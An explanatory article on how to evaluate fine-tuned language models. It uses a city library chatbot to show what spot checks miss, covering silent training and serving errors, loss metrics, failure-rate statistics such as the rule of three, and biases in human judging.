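# Evaluating fine-tuned language models: what spot checks show and what a full evaluation requires

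## What is being tested when someone spot-checks a fine-tuned model?

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a very large collection of writing. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it does or how it answers. People who fine-tune a model often test it with a spot check, in which they type a few prompts of their own choosing and judge the answers by eye. They use no fixed set of questions or scoring rule, and they don't compare the results with the starting model (the model before fine-tuning).

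Suppose a city library downloads an open model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights). The library's developer fine-tunes the model on 4,000 past staff replies to readers' questions, connects it to a search over the library's rules and opening hours, and puts it behind a chat page. The developer then tries ten questions on the page, and all ten answers look right. What these answers show depends on everything between the question and the reply, including the parts that aren't visible on the chat page.

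### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. According to *Chat templates*, a page in Hugging Face's software documentation, all language models "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they were trained for conversation.

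The software has to turn a conversation into one long sequence using a chat template, which is fixed markup that wraps each turn and shows where the user stops and the assistant starts. Even models built on the same starting model can use different templates. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on the same 7-billion-parameter model, one of which marks the user's messages with instruction tags while the other uses markers that name the speaker. Using the wrong markers doesn't change a model's weights, but Hugging Face warns that it would make either model perform drastically worse. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

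The picking step has a setting of its own, the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. If $p_i$ is the model's own probability for token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws from

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model assigns three candidates for a closing time probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Temperature 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 0, by convention, the software always picks the most probable candidate. If the third candidate is wrong, that error appears in about one answer in ten at temperature 1 and about one in fifty at 0.5. Researchers choose the temperature to suit their question. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 100 small models, used one answer per problem at temperature 0 for one measure and sixteen answers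 per problem at temperature 1 for others. A developer who asks a question once, at the software's default temperature, sees only one sample of the model's possible answers.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

During fine-tuning, a training program runs the model over the examples, measures how badly it predicted them and nudges the weights to make the prediction better. In full fine-tuning, every weight can move. The popular alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ the modified version is

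$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices, $r$ (the rank) is their narrow dimension and $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the change. The saving comes from the thinness. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers; at rank 64, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 524,000, or 3 per cent of that. The trained $A$ and $B$ matrices form an adapter, which the developer can save as a small file apart from the model.

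At the library's scale, LoRA, the cheaper method, gives a model hardly worse than full fine-tuning does. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) reports experiments close to the library's, using nine models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 examples from four commercial tasks. Full fine-tuning predicted unseen examples at least as well as LoRA in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA recovered a median 98 per cent of the improvement. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that the two methods performed equally well on small and medium datasets, but that LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity.

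The two methods change the weights differently. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared them in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own answers rather than from example replies. LoRA changed the weights about a seventh as much as the other method and left the token input and output layers unchanged. The library uses a different kind of training, so the factor of seven may not apply to it.

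Suppose the library's developer uses LoRA. Thinking Machines follow the standard practice of starting $B$ at zero, so $BA$ is zero before the first training step and the model is identical to the starting model. If the adapter learns almost nothing, or the serving software fails to load it, the system still runs without crashing and responds as a fluent, polite, general-purpose chatbot.

$A$, by contrast, starts at random values, and the training program also shuffles the examples. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so runs with the same seed have the same starting values and order. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between their training recipes. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed, and the score moved by 7.7 points, more than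 any effect of data or recipe they had measured. Their models and task differ a good deal from the library's, so that figure doesn't apply to the library's model. But the library's model is also one of a range of models that the same data and settings could have produced.

### What the training loss measures

While training runs, the developer watches a falling curve. The curve shows the loss, the average surprise of the model at the example text:

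$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual next token in the staff member's reply, after the reader's question and the reply so far, and $N$ is the number of reply tokens counted. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

A low loss means that the model assigns high probability to the tokens in the staff's replies. This is related to writing useful replies, but the loss weights every token equally, while some tokens matter more to readers. In a 40-token reply, for example, a single token might give the closing time the reader wanted. Early in training, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to each of the 39 ordinary tokens and 0.30 to the correct time, for a loss of 0.133. Later, it assigns 0.95 to each ordinary token and 0.20 to the correct time, for a loss of 0.090. The loss has fallen by about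 a third because the model has learned the staff's phrasing, even though the model is now less likely to give the correct time.

A second gap between the loss and how the model is used is that the loss scores each token given the real text before it, while in use the model continues from its own output, including its mistakes. Qi and colleagues list this mismatch as one reason problem-solving ability is hard to forecast.

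A model can also lower its loss on the training examples by memorising them. The usual remedy is a held-out set of examples, which the developer keeps out of training and out of every decision made during development. Developers may use a separate set of unseen examples, called a validation set, to choose settings. The loss on it is called the validation loss. Once a validation set has guided a choice, it no longer counts as held out. For the library, a held-out set would be real readers' questions, with good replies, that the developer had not used in training or development.

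Validation loss is a better guide to a model's ability than training loss, but its reliability depends on what differs between the models being compared. In the initial large-scale training of models, it tracks ability closely. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that runs of different sizes and data strategies all fell on a single curve relating validation loss to performance on other tasks. The relationship is less consistent for fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model grade the fine-tuned models' answers on each commercial task. When the model, task and training method were held fixed, lower validation loss went with better grades, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88 (−1 would be perfect agreement). This relationship did not hold between model families. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar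 size on some of the tasks but also received lower grades.

Validation loss and grades also diverged as training continued. When the same researchers trained repeatedly on the 5,000 examples, validation loss reached its lowest point after about two passes and then rose, by 40 to 120 per cent on the harder tasks, while the grades held steady or improved. The steady grades are less surprising because the training examples had been selected to satisfy the same grader. Loss can also improve while answers get worse. *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* (2026) reports that, in an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on mathematics, higher learning rates (larger adjustments to the model at each step) improved validation loss under the standard training algorithm but lowered scores on school maths problems. The paper promotes a rival algorithm, and this finding helps its case. Still, loss can evidently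 mislead in either direction, so somebody has to look at the answers.

One organised way to test a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models on equal terms. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used one with 5,156 Greek items in mathematics, common sense and logic. In every prompt, they requested a final line in a set format, and a program checked that line against the correct answer. No public benchmark covers the borrowing rules of one city library, which is partly why the developer of that library's model tests it by typing in questions.

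### The spot check, step by step

The developer loads a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. The software applies a chat template and a temperature, usually by default. The developer types a question that comes to mind, perhaps about renewing a library book, finds the reply sensible, and types another. After a handful of answers that look good, the developer stops testing.

Unsloth's *Fine-tuning Guide*, the manual for a popular fine-tuning tool, suggests that beginners evaluate a new model by chatting with it to see whether "it's to your liking", and mentions that automated evaluation can take a long time. Professionals often start the same way. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, 12 of whom described starting with informal "vibe checks". Most of the 19 worked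 with models hosted by other companies rather than fine-tuning their own.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines the broader practice, vibe-testing, as testing in which users adapt both the prompts and the standards of judgement to suit themselves. In the paper's survey of 51 mostly technical users, 82 per cent had done it. A spot check is a short, fairly casual version in which the tester also chooses which settings to leave alone and when to stop. The library's developer wrote the ten questions, knew the answers, and had good reason to want a good result.

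### Model, interface and integrated system

The developer would probably describe the result as "the model works". The ten answers came from something larger.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews the definitions used in research, standards and law, and proposes a workable boundary between models and systems. A model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture. A system is one or more models together with an interface for inputs and outputs, any other components, and the configuration that connects them. A LoRA adapter is part of the model because training produced it. The search database, the temperature setting and the system prompt (standing instructions that the software adds before every conversation) are part of the system but not the model. Filters that screen questions or answers are a borderline case, since some contain trained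 parameters and others are plain rules. The paper does not classify chat templates, but by its definitions a template falls outside the model, even though the model needs the right one to work properly.

European law makes a similar distinction between a model and a system. Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, states that a model needs further components, "for example a user interface", to become an AI system. The European Commission also treats an interface as a component of the system.

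It helps to treat the interface separately, which gives the library three things to test. The model is the downloaded weights plus the adapter. The interface is the chat page, including the box readers type in, how the answer appears, whether it links to the rule it relies on, and what a reader can do when it is wrong. The integrated system is the model and interface working together with the search, system prompt, template, temperature and serving software.

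A correct answer from the whole system does not show that each part works. Suppose one of the ten questions was about Saturday hours. The search found the page with the hours, the software pasted it into the prompt, and the model restated them. The starting model, without fine-tuning, might have done equally well. Wrong answers are just as hard to trace. van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had collected plenty of evaluation results but could not act on them, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search or the model. The developer's ten questions also barely test the interface, since the person who built a page is the person least likely to misread it.

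People usually make two claims after a successful spot check. The first is that the answers are correct, complete enough to act on, faithful to the library's rules and written in a suitable tone. The second is that this quality is stable when something changes that shouldn't matter. For example, a second reader might ask the same question, perhaps in clumsier words, or the developer might retrain the model with another seed or update the serving software. The library could make either claim about the model or about the whole system, and evidence about one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

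The developer asked each question once, of one checkpoint, and liked all ten answers. What does the library now know?

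## Does a passed spot check show that training worked?

Ten good answers in a spot check do not confirm that training ran without errors, because many training faults leave the logs clean and the answers fluent. Even critics of spot checks tend to overestimate them when they say that good answers confirm only an error-free run.

### What ten good answers rule out

If the library's ten replies were fluent, polite and on topic, then the weights loaded more or less correctly, since a model with badly scrambled weights produces gibberish. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number, roughly matches the one the model learned with. If the numbers stood for the wrong words, the output would be incoherent. The chat template can't be far off either, because the model replied to the questions instead of continuing them.

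The model also hasn't collapsed into repeating itself, at least on these ten questions. But collapse often affects only some of a model's answers. Apertus is a family of open models from Swiss public research institutions. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* that the 70-billion-parameter model's rate of degenerate output was 10.6 per cent before one training stage and 3.3 per cent after it. A check of ten answers could easily miss a fault that occurs at the lower rate.

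Some of the intended style may be visible too. If the library's staff always close with the number of the enquiry desk and the starting model never does, a reply ending with that number is decent evidence that training changed the model and that the chat page uses the changed version. (It is no evidence at all if the system prompt asks for the number.)

Software engineers would call most of this a smoke test, a quick test that a program starts and produces output. *Spatial Atlas* (Sharma, 2026) describes such a run for an AI agent system. Four processing paths each wrote eight predictions without a retry, and nobody scored them. Sharma concludes that the run "establishes operational integrity only". The library's developer did somewhat more by reading the answers.

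### Faults that raise no alarm

A silent error is a fault in training or serving that raises no error message and leaves the output looking plausible. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 88 silent training errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. The user's own code accounted for 32 per cent, the training framework for another 32 per cent, and mathematical operations, hardware and compilers for most of the rest. Training can therefore go wrong even when the user's own code is correct. The researchers picked well-documented cases, so we can't use the collection to estimate how common silent errors are.

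In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) systematically checked five newly released models on up to three training frameworks at Amazon and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had followed their recipe and trained stably to the end. Most of these large models were spread over dozens of processors, and the library's small adapter would avoid several of the problems. But the largest group of silent problems, 11 of the 32, concerned which tokens the model trained on, and that can go wrong on any machine.

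**The template or tokenizer may differ between training and use.** Suppose the library's training program marks the start of a reply differently from the chat page. The model has learned the staff's style in a format that the chat page never produces, so it partly reverts to the starting model's behavior. The answers still read well, and if the staff's style seems faint, the developer will probably blame the training examples.

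In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran (2026) ran the same fine-tuning job in PyTorch and in a separately written framework. The job trained a LoRA adapter for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 168,574 clinical questions and answers. Comparing the two runs exposed 17 faults that development on a single implementation had missed. According to Wen and colleagues, the fault with the largest effect on the trained model was in the data formatting. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoTrainess* that AI agents fine-tuning models on their own also made formatting mistakes, sometimes failing to use the correct chat template.

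**Loss on the wrong tokens.** A loss mask sets which tokens count towards the loss. For the library, only the tokens in the staff's replies should count. If the mask also includes the questions, then in an example with a 60-token question and a 40-token reply, 60 per cent of the counted tokens train the model to imitate readers. The other 40 per cent still train it to reply, so the result is a weaker version of what the developer wanted.

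A mask can also leave out too much. Wen and colleagues found that the mask for one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, omitted the token that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. A developer who starts from a chat model may not notice, because the starting model could already end its replies, and a length limit in the serving software can cut off any that run on.

**Wrong averaging.** Training programs update a model's weights after processing a batch of examples. When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the program splits it into smaller batches, adds up their gradients (the directions in which the weights should move) and makes a single update. This is called gradient accumulation. According to *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability* (2024), four accumulated batches of 8 should have exactly the same effect as one batch of 32.

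For years, widely used libraries got this wrong. Let $S_g$ be the summed loss over the counted tokens in small batch $g$, $m_g$ the number of those tokens, and $G$ the number of small batches. The correct loss and the one that the libraries computed were

$$L_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\sum_{g=1}^{G}S_g}{\sum_{g=1}^{G}m_g},\qquad L_{\text{naive}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{S_g}{m_g}.$$

The correct and naive losses agree when every small batch has the same number of counted tokens, but library replies vary a lot in length. If a 10-token reply with an average loss of 2.0 per token and a 190-token reply with an average of 1.0 are processed separately, the correct loss is 210/200, or 1.05, while the naive one is 1.5. The naive formula gives each token in the short reply 19 times the weight of a token in the long one. Training then favours brief replies about closing times over careful explanations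 of inter-library loan rules.

The primary account is Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (15 October 2024), which credits a researcher named Zhaofeng with finding the fault in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it that October. When Unsloth split the same total batch size into more parts, the reported loss rose. Unsloth also offers a proof that the reported loss is always too high, but the proof assumes that short and long texts have the same total loss. If short texts had the lower loss per token, the reported loss would be too low. A day later, Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) confirmed the fault in the company's own training library and described the fix, which is to add up the losses and then divide once by the total number of counted tokens. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* now specifies that this total includes only the tokens the model has to predict.

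To measure the effect of the gradient accumulation fault, Unsloth compared LoRA adapters trained with and without accumulation. The distances between their weights were 0.0196 to 0.0286, against 0.0068 for unavoidable rounding error. These distances don't translate directly into a difference in the models' answers. People had been fine-tuning with the fault for years, and the outputs presumably seemed good to them. Somebody found the fault by comparing losses with accumulation on and off.

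A spot check can pass even when the chat page isn't using the trained model. If the page fails to load its adapter, it serves the starting model. In the library's case, the search would still supply the opening hours and the system prompt would still supply a polite tone, so the ten answers could all be right. Confusing one model file with another can have the same effect. When Yu and colleagues removed the tools that standardised how their agents trained and handed over models, training commands failed no more often, but failures in evaluation rose from 7.6 to 12.0 per cent. They suggest that it had become less clear which trained model the evaluation should use.

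Sometimes the weights hardly change during training. Wen and colleagues found a run in which 92 per cent of the sampled weights that should have changed at a step kept their old value, while the loss looked normal. The run stored its weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format in which the values nearest to 0.02 are about 0.00012 away from it. The learning rate was 0.000005, and an update of roughly that size to a weight of 0.02 rounds back to 0.02. Full fine-tuning is more prone to this problem than LoRA, which usually uses higher learning rates.

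A spot check can make the model look better than it is if the test questions also appear in the training data. If the developer took the ten questions from the same inbox as the 4,000 training examples, the model may be repeating replies it saw in training. Such leaks can be accidental. Xu and colleagues compared their fine-tuning data with 595 benchmarks and flagged 9,114 samples in one public multilingual dataset. They read 100 of these at random and estimated that about 71 per cent were genuine translations of benchmark questions. In another dataset, almost all of the removed samples were unrelated to any benchmark, so automatic matches need human review.

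### A stage dropped for the wrong reason

Apertus 1.5 shows how a silent error can mislead experts who do far more than spot checks. After their initial training, the models went through several more stages, ending with DPO and then SDPO. In DPO, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. SDPO teaches it to follow the Apertus charter, a published statement of principles. The model answers a prompt, and a second model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes feedback. The software then computes how probable each token of the answer would be if the first model had seen that feedback, and training moves the model towards these probabilities.

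In the first experiments, SDPO made the 70-billion-parameter model worse, most visibly at mathematics. The team released that model without the SDPO stage but kept the stage for the 8-billion-parameter model. After the release, Xu and colleagues traced the decline to an inconsistent tokenizer configuration between the DPO and SDPO runs. With the configuration fixed, training was stable. Charter alignment rose by 2.4 per cent and coding by 1.1 per cent, chat fell by 1.2 per cent, and most other abilities stayed the same.

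A tokenizer's configuration can determine, for example, whether a special token precedes the text. Such details matter in SDPO because it trains on token probabilities, which depend on every preceding token. The team's benchmarks showed the symptom but couldn't distinguish a flaw in the method from a flaw in the software that implemented it, and the natural conclusion, that SDPO makes large models worse at mathematics, was wrong. Few people would have traced the problem to the tokenizer by chatting with the model. The mistake had little effect on the 70B model, since the repaired stage brought only modest gains.

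### Checks that test the pipeline

The easiest useful check is to look at the tokens. The developer prints one training example exactly as the model receives it, with the counted tokens marked, then sends the same question through the chat page's software and prints the result. The two sequences should match up to the start of the reply. The library's sequences won't match, even with a correct template, because the chat page adds a system prompt and search results that the 4,000 training examples never contained. This may be deliberate, but the developer should know about it. Wen and colleagues run a stricter check on every training example, requiring an exact match with tokens and labels built from the model's official template and tokenizer. This check needs no graphics processor, and it found most of the token and mask faults before training started.

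Another standard check is to overfit a tiny batch. The developer trains a throwaway adapter on perhaps eight examples until the loss is close to zero, then asks the same eight questions through the serving software at temperature 0, with the search and system prompt switched off. The model should reproduce the staff's replies almost word for word. If the loss doesn't fall, the updates probably aren't reaching the weights. If it falls but the model doesn't reproduce the replies, the fault is between training and serving, most likely in the adapter or the template.

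This test can miss errors in how the program averages the loss over tokens, because the weighting doesn't matter when the model can drive the loss on every token to zero. To check the averaging, the developer can compute the loss on 16 examples at once and again in 16 accumulated pieces, and see whether the figures agree. Ready-made tools can do some of this checking. For example, *torchtest2* (2026) offers sanity checks for PyTorch models in a single call.

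Saving and loading need their own test. Wen and colleagues train for one step at a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and require the exported weights to match the originals bit for bit. Before loading a model, they also fill every weight with a "not a number" marker, so that any weight the loader skips is easy to spot. In one case the loader had swapped rows and columns in part of the model gpt-oss-20b. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the loss of about 12.2 that uniform guessing among 200,000 tokens would give. It still fell during training, and the run passed the checks for stable training. A spot check before training would very probably have caught the error.

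The developer can then give the training program and the serving software the same token sequence and compare the probability that each assigns to every token. Small differences are normal, and Xu and colleagues note that even their two serving programs don't give numerically identical results. The developer should therefore base the tolerance on measured noise, meaning how much the results vary when nothing is wrong. In a related comparison of gradients, Wen and colleagues set their tolerance at four times the noise. Runs without known defects reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and the failing steps with known defects reached at least 4.35 times, so the tolerance worked, but by a narrow margin.

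To check that the adapter is in use, the developer can run a few dozen prompts at temperature 0 with the adapter on and off. If all the answers are identical, this suggests that the adapter is missing or has learned almost nothing. The developer can tell which by comparing token probabilities, which stay exactly the same if the adapter is missing. If the answers differ, the adapter is changing the model's output, but the change may not be an improvement.

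Larger projects automate such checks. Every Apertus release candidate must pass a suite of roughly 65 compatibility checks before distribution. According to Xu and colleagues, these cover the prompt's format and opening token, repetitive output, image and audio inputs, the separation of the model's reasoning from its answer, tool use, and streamed replies. The team also serves the models from every training stage side by side and compares their answers to the same prompts. The suite tests finished candidates, so it could still miss a mismatch between two training runs.

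### Watching the run itself

Researchers have also built tools that look for silent errors during training. *TTrace* (2025) observes that a faulty program's loss and gradient curves can stay close to the correct ones for many steps. Its tool therefore compares intermediate values with those of a reference run, and uses a mathematical bound on rounding error to distinguish real errors from rounding differences.

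Jiang and colleagues' system, TrainCheck, first records what happens inside a few training programs that are known to work, such as official tutorials. It uses these records to infer invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout training, and the conditions under which each rule applies. For example, an update step must change the model's weights. TrainCheck then checks these rules while a new job runs, so it doesn't need a reference run of the same job.

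Checking a simple rule during training can catch a fault that isn't visible in the loss. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, was trained on 384 processors, which kept copies of certain small layers that should have stayed identical. A bug applied one correction to the copies on the first processor only, and the copies drifted apart for 10 days without visibly affecting the loss. A check that the copies were equal would have failed almost at once. In a small reproduction of the bug, TrainCheck reported it one step after it first took effect.

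The researchers reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Monitors of loss, accuracy and gradient size together caught two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. When TrainCheck learned its rules from five or six example programs, fewer than 2 per cent of the rules raised false alarms on healthy programs. The checking typically slowed training by less than 2 per cent. TrainCheck also found six unknown bugs behind open problem reports. In one case, a user had adapted a program to run on several processors, and every update went to a set of weights that the model no longer used.

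These results are strong for faults in program logic, but TrainCheck is less suited to faults in new code that its examples never exercise. Wen and colleagues make a related objection to checks that take their references from training code, because when a framework first supports a new model, its runs share the new code and can share its faults. They take their own references from the model's official release. TrainCheck missed two errors. One made training stop too early. The other was in the function that saves the model, so training ran correctly but the saved file was wrong. To catch the second error, the developer has to load the saved model and compare its outputs with those of the model still in memory.

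## What can ten good answers say about how often the model fails?

Suppose the pipeline checks all pass and the ten answers came from the fine-tuned model. The library now wants to know how often readers will get a bad answer. Ten good answers are weak evidence about that, as a short calculation shows.

### The arithmetic of a clean sheet

Let $p$ be the share of readers' questions on which the system fails, where a failure is any answer that is wrong or would mislead the reader. If the developer draws $n$ questions at random, each one goes well with probability $1-p$, so

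$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n.$$

A model that fails on 5 per cent of questions has a chance of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, of answering all ten questions well and passing the developer's check.

The same formula can be run backwards to find the failure rates that ten clean answers make implausible. By convention, a rate counts as implausible if it would produce a clean sheet less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

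$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If ten answers are all good, the 95 per cent upper bound on the model's failure rate is 26 per cent. For twenty good answers, it is 14 per cent. A model that fails on more than 26 per cent of questions would give at least one bad answer in a set of ten at least 95 per cent of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, and it doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being lower.

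For larger samples, the bound is roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. This shortcut is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were claiming no deaths or even no complications from the new keyhole operations. They advised using it only for more than 30 cases. For ten answers it gives 30 per cent, a little above the exact figure.

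| Clean answers in a row | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 5% | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | almost 0 | 5% |

If the chat page gets 300 questions a week, ten clean answers are compatible with anything from no bad answers to about 78 a week. To lower the upper bound to three a week, the developer would need 299 clean answers.

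No one can read enough answers by hand to measure rarer failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 2,995 clean answers to support the claim that a model fails less than once in a thousand. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes models that typically showed no failures in 2,000 runs each, before or after fine-tuning on secure examples. By the rule of three, each model's failure rate was probably below 0.15 per cent, but the runs couldn't show whether fine-tuning had lowered it.

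### What one bad answer adds

One wrong answer about whether the library opens on Sundays shows that the fault exists, however many good answers follow. Good answers can never show that a fault is absent, and they give only an upper bound on how common it is.

A single bad answer is poor evidence about frequency, though. With one failure in ten, the 95 per cent lower and upper limits on the failure rate are 0.5 and 39 per cent. Kaur weighs such results by comparing how probable they are under different failure rates. For the library, ten clean answers are 3.2 times as probable if the system fails on 10 per cent of questions as if it fails on 20 per cent. Even one failure in ten favours the 10 per cent rate, by 1.4 to 1, because a system that fails on 20 per cent of questions would usually have failed more than once. Ten clean answers barely distinguish a 1 per cent rate from a 2 per cent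 rate (1.1 to 1), while one failure favours the higher rate by 1.8 to 1. A spot check is therefore some help in telling a terrible system from a mediocre one, but almost none in telling a mediocre one from a good one.

A developer who sees a bad answer usually edits the system prompt and asks again. Even if the second answer is good, the developer should restart the count with new questions rather than record ten out of ten, because the system has now been adjusted to the question it failed.

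### Where the questions come from

These figures assume that the developer drew the questions at random from the ones readers ask, but the library's developer made them up after months of working with staff replies. Such questions tend to resemble the training data, covering one topic each in full sentences and naming every service correctly. Readers don't say which branch they mean, ask two things at once, or want to know whether a late fee will stop them from using the computers tomorrow.

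The overall failure rate is an average over types of question,

$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of questions of type $k$ and $p_k$ is the failure rate on them. Suppose 80 per cent of readers' questions are routine, with a failure rate of 1 per cent, and 20 per cent are unusual, with a failure rate of 30 per cent. The overall rate is 6.8 per cent. A developer who asks only routine questions has a 90 per cent chance of ten clean answers. With enough patience, the developer might even collect 299 of them and conclude that the system fails less than 1 per cent of the time. That would be a fair conclusion about routine questions and wrong by a factor of about seven for the library. More prompts reduce chance error, but they do nothing about biased selection. Kaur makes the point in general form: without some assumption linking the test questions to real use, a clean test puts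 no upper bound at all on failures in real use.

The example matters more because failures tend to cluster rather than spread evenly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated test questions by filling in templates with different values, and found that failures concentrated on particular values. Taking a majority vote over several answers removed many of the inconsistent failures and left the remaining ones even more concentrated. On some templates, two of the models made no errors within a budget of 100,000 evaluations. A tester who happened to pick one of those templates would learn nothing about the others.

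Developers also have trouble guessing where the failures will be. Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who were building products such as banking chatbots. Colleagues and early users who tried the systems kept running into cases that nobody had anticipated, and some users would "try anything", including requests unrelated to banking. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but it will surprise few people who have released a chatbot to the public.

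Ten questions provide less information if some of them are similar. If five of the developer's questions are about opening hours and five are about renewals, the answers within each group will tend to be right or wrong together. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of questions by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the group size and $\rho$ the correlation within a group. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, ten questions provide about as much information as three independent ones. The correction is approximate, but even three independent clean answers would give an upper bound of 63 per cent on the failure rate.

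### One answer per question

The developer also asked each question only once. This doesn't bias the estimate of the overall failure rate, provided that the questions are a random sample and the settings match those on the live page. A developer with time to read 100 answers will learn more about that rate from 100 questions than from ten questions asked ten times each. But one good answer to a particular question doesn't show that the system can answer it reliably. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found failures under repeated sampling even at temperature 0.

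In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how people reason about the range of answers a model can give. They first interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. The researchers distrusted single outputs and often sampled five to ten to see what a prompt tended to produce. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times, hoping to see rare behaviors. Less careful users may rely on very few outputs. The paper cites earlier work in which people stopped testing once the behavior they wanted appeared, or gave up on a promising prompt after one failure.

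The team then built a tool that merges many outputs into one branching graph, and compared it with a plain list in three online experiments with 47, 44 and 40 participants. The graph made people about 12 percentage points more accurate at judging which of two sets of outputs was more varied. The list was better for details, with an advantage of about 6 points on questions about a single set of 20 outputs, such as which one was implausible, and 10 points on finding specific differences between two sets. No group saw only one output, so the experiments don't measure how much people gain from seeing twenty. But they suggest having somebody read the library's outputs as a plain list, because the typical fault there is a wrong detail such as a closing time.

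### The person judging

The arithmetic so far also assumes that the developer notices every bad answer. If the developer notices only seven in ten, the bound after ten apparently clean answers rises from 26 to 37 per cent. Fluent wrong answers are easy to miss. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they merged separate criteria into a few general impressions.

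The developer also knows which model wrote the answers, which may affect their judgment. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people which of two passages better matched a given literary style, one from a translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and the other from GPT-4. Without labels, people chose the GPT-4 passage 55.3 per cent of the time. With correct labels this fell to 47.8 per cent, and with the labels swapped it rose to 61.5 per cent, a difference of 13.7 points on identical texts. The labels shifted the choices of 13 language models by 34.3 points, so replacing the human judges with models wouldn't have helped. The study measured a preference for human authors, so the size of the effect may be different when developers judge their own model.

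Medical trials are a closer parallel, because the people who assess patients may know who received the new treatment. According to *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, when assessors knew, odds ratios for subjective yes-or-no outcomes were about 36 per cent more favourable to the treatment. The difference was negligible across objective and subjective outcomes combined. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also found signs of exaggeration, with low to moderate certainty. For the library, this suggests that hiding the model's identity matters little when checking a closing time but a good deal when judging whether a reply is clear or helpful.

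A person's standards can also change while they grade outputs. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift" after watching nine people grade the output of a program that extracted names from tweets. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing the outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

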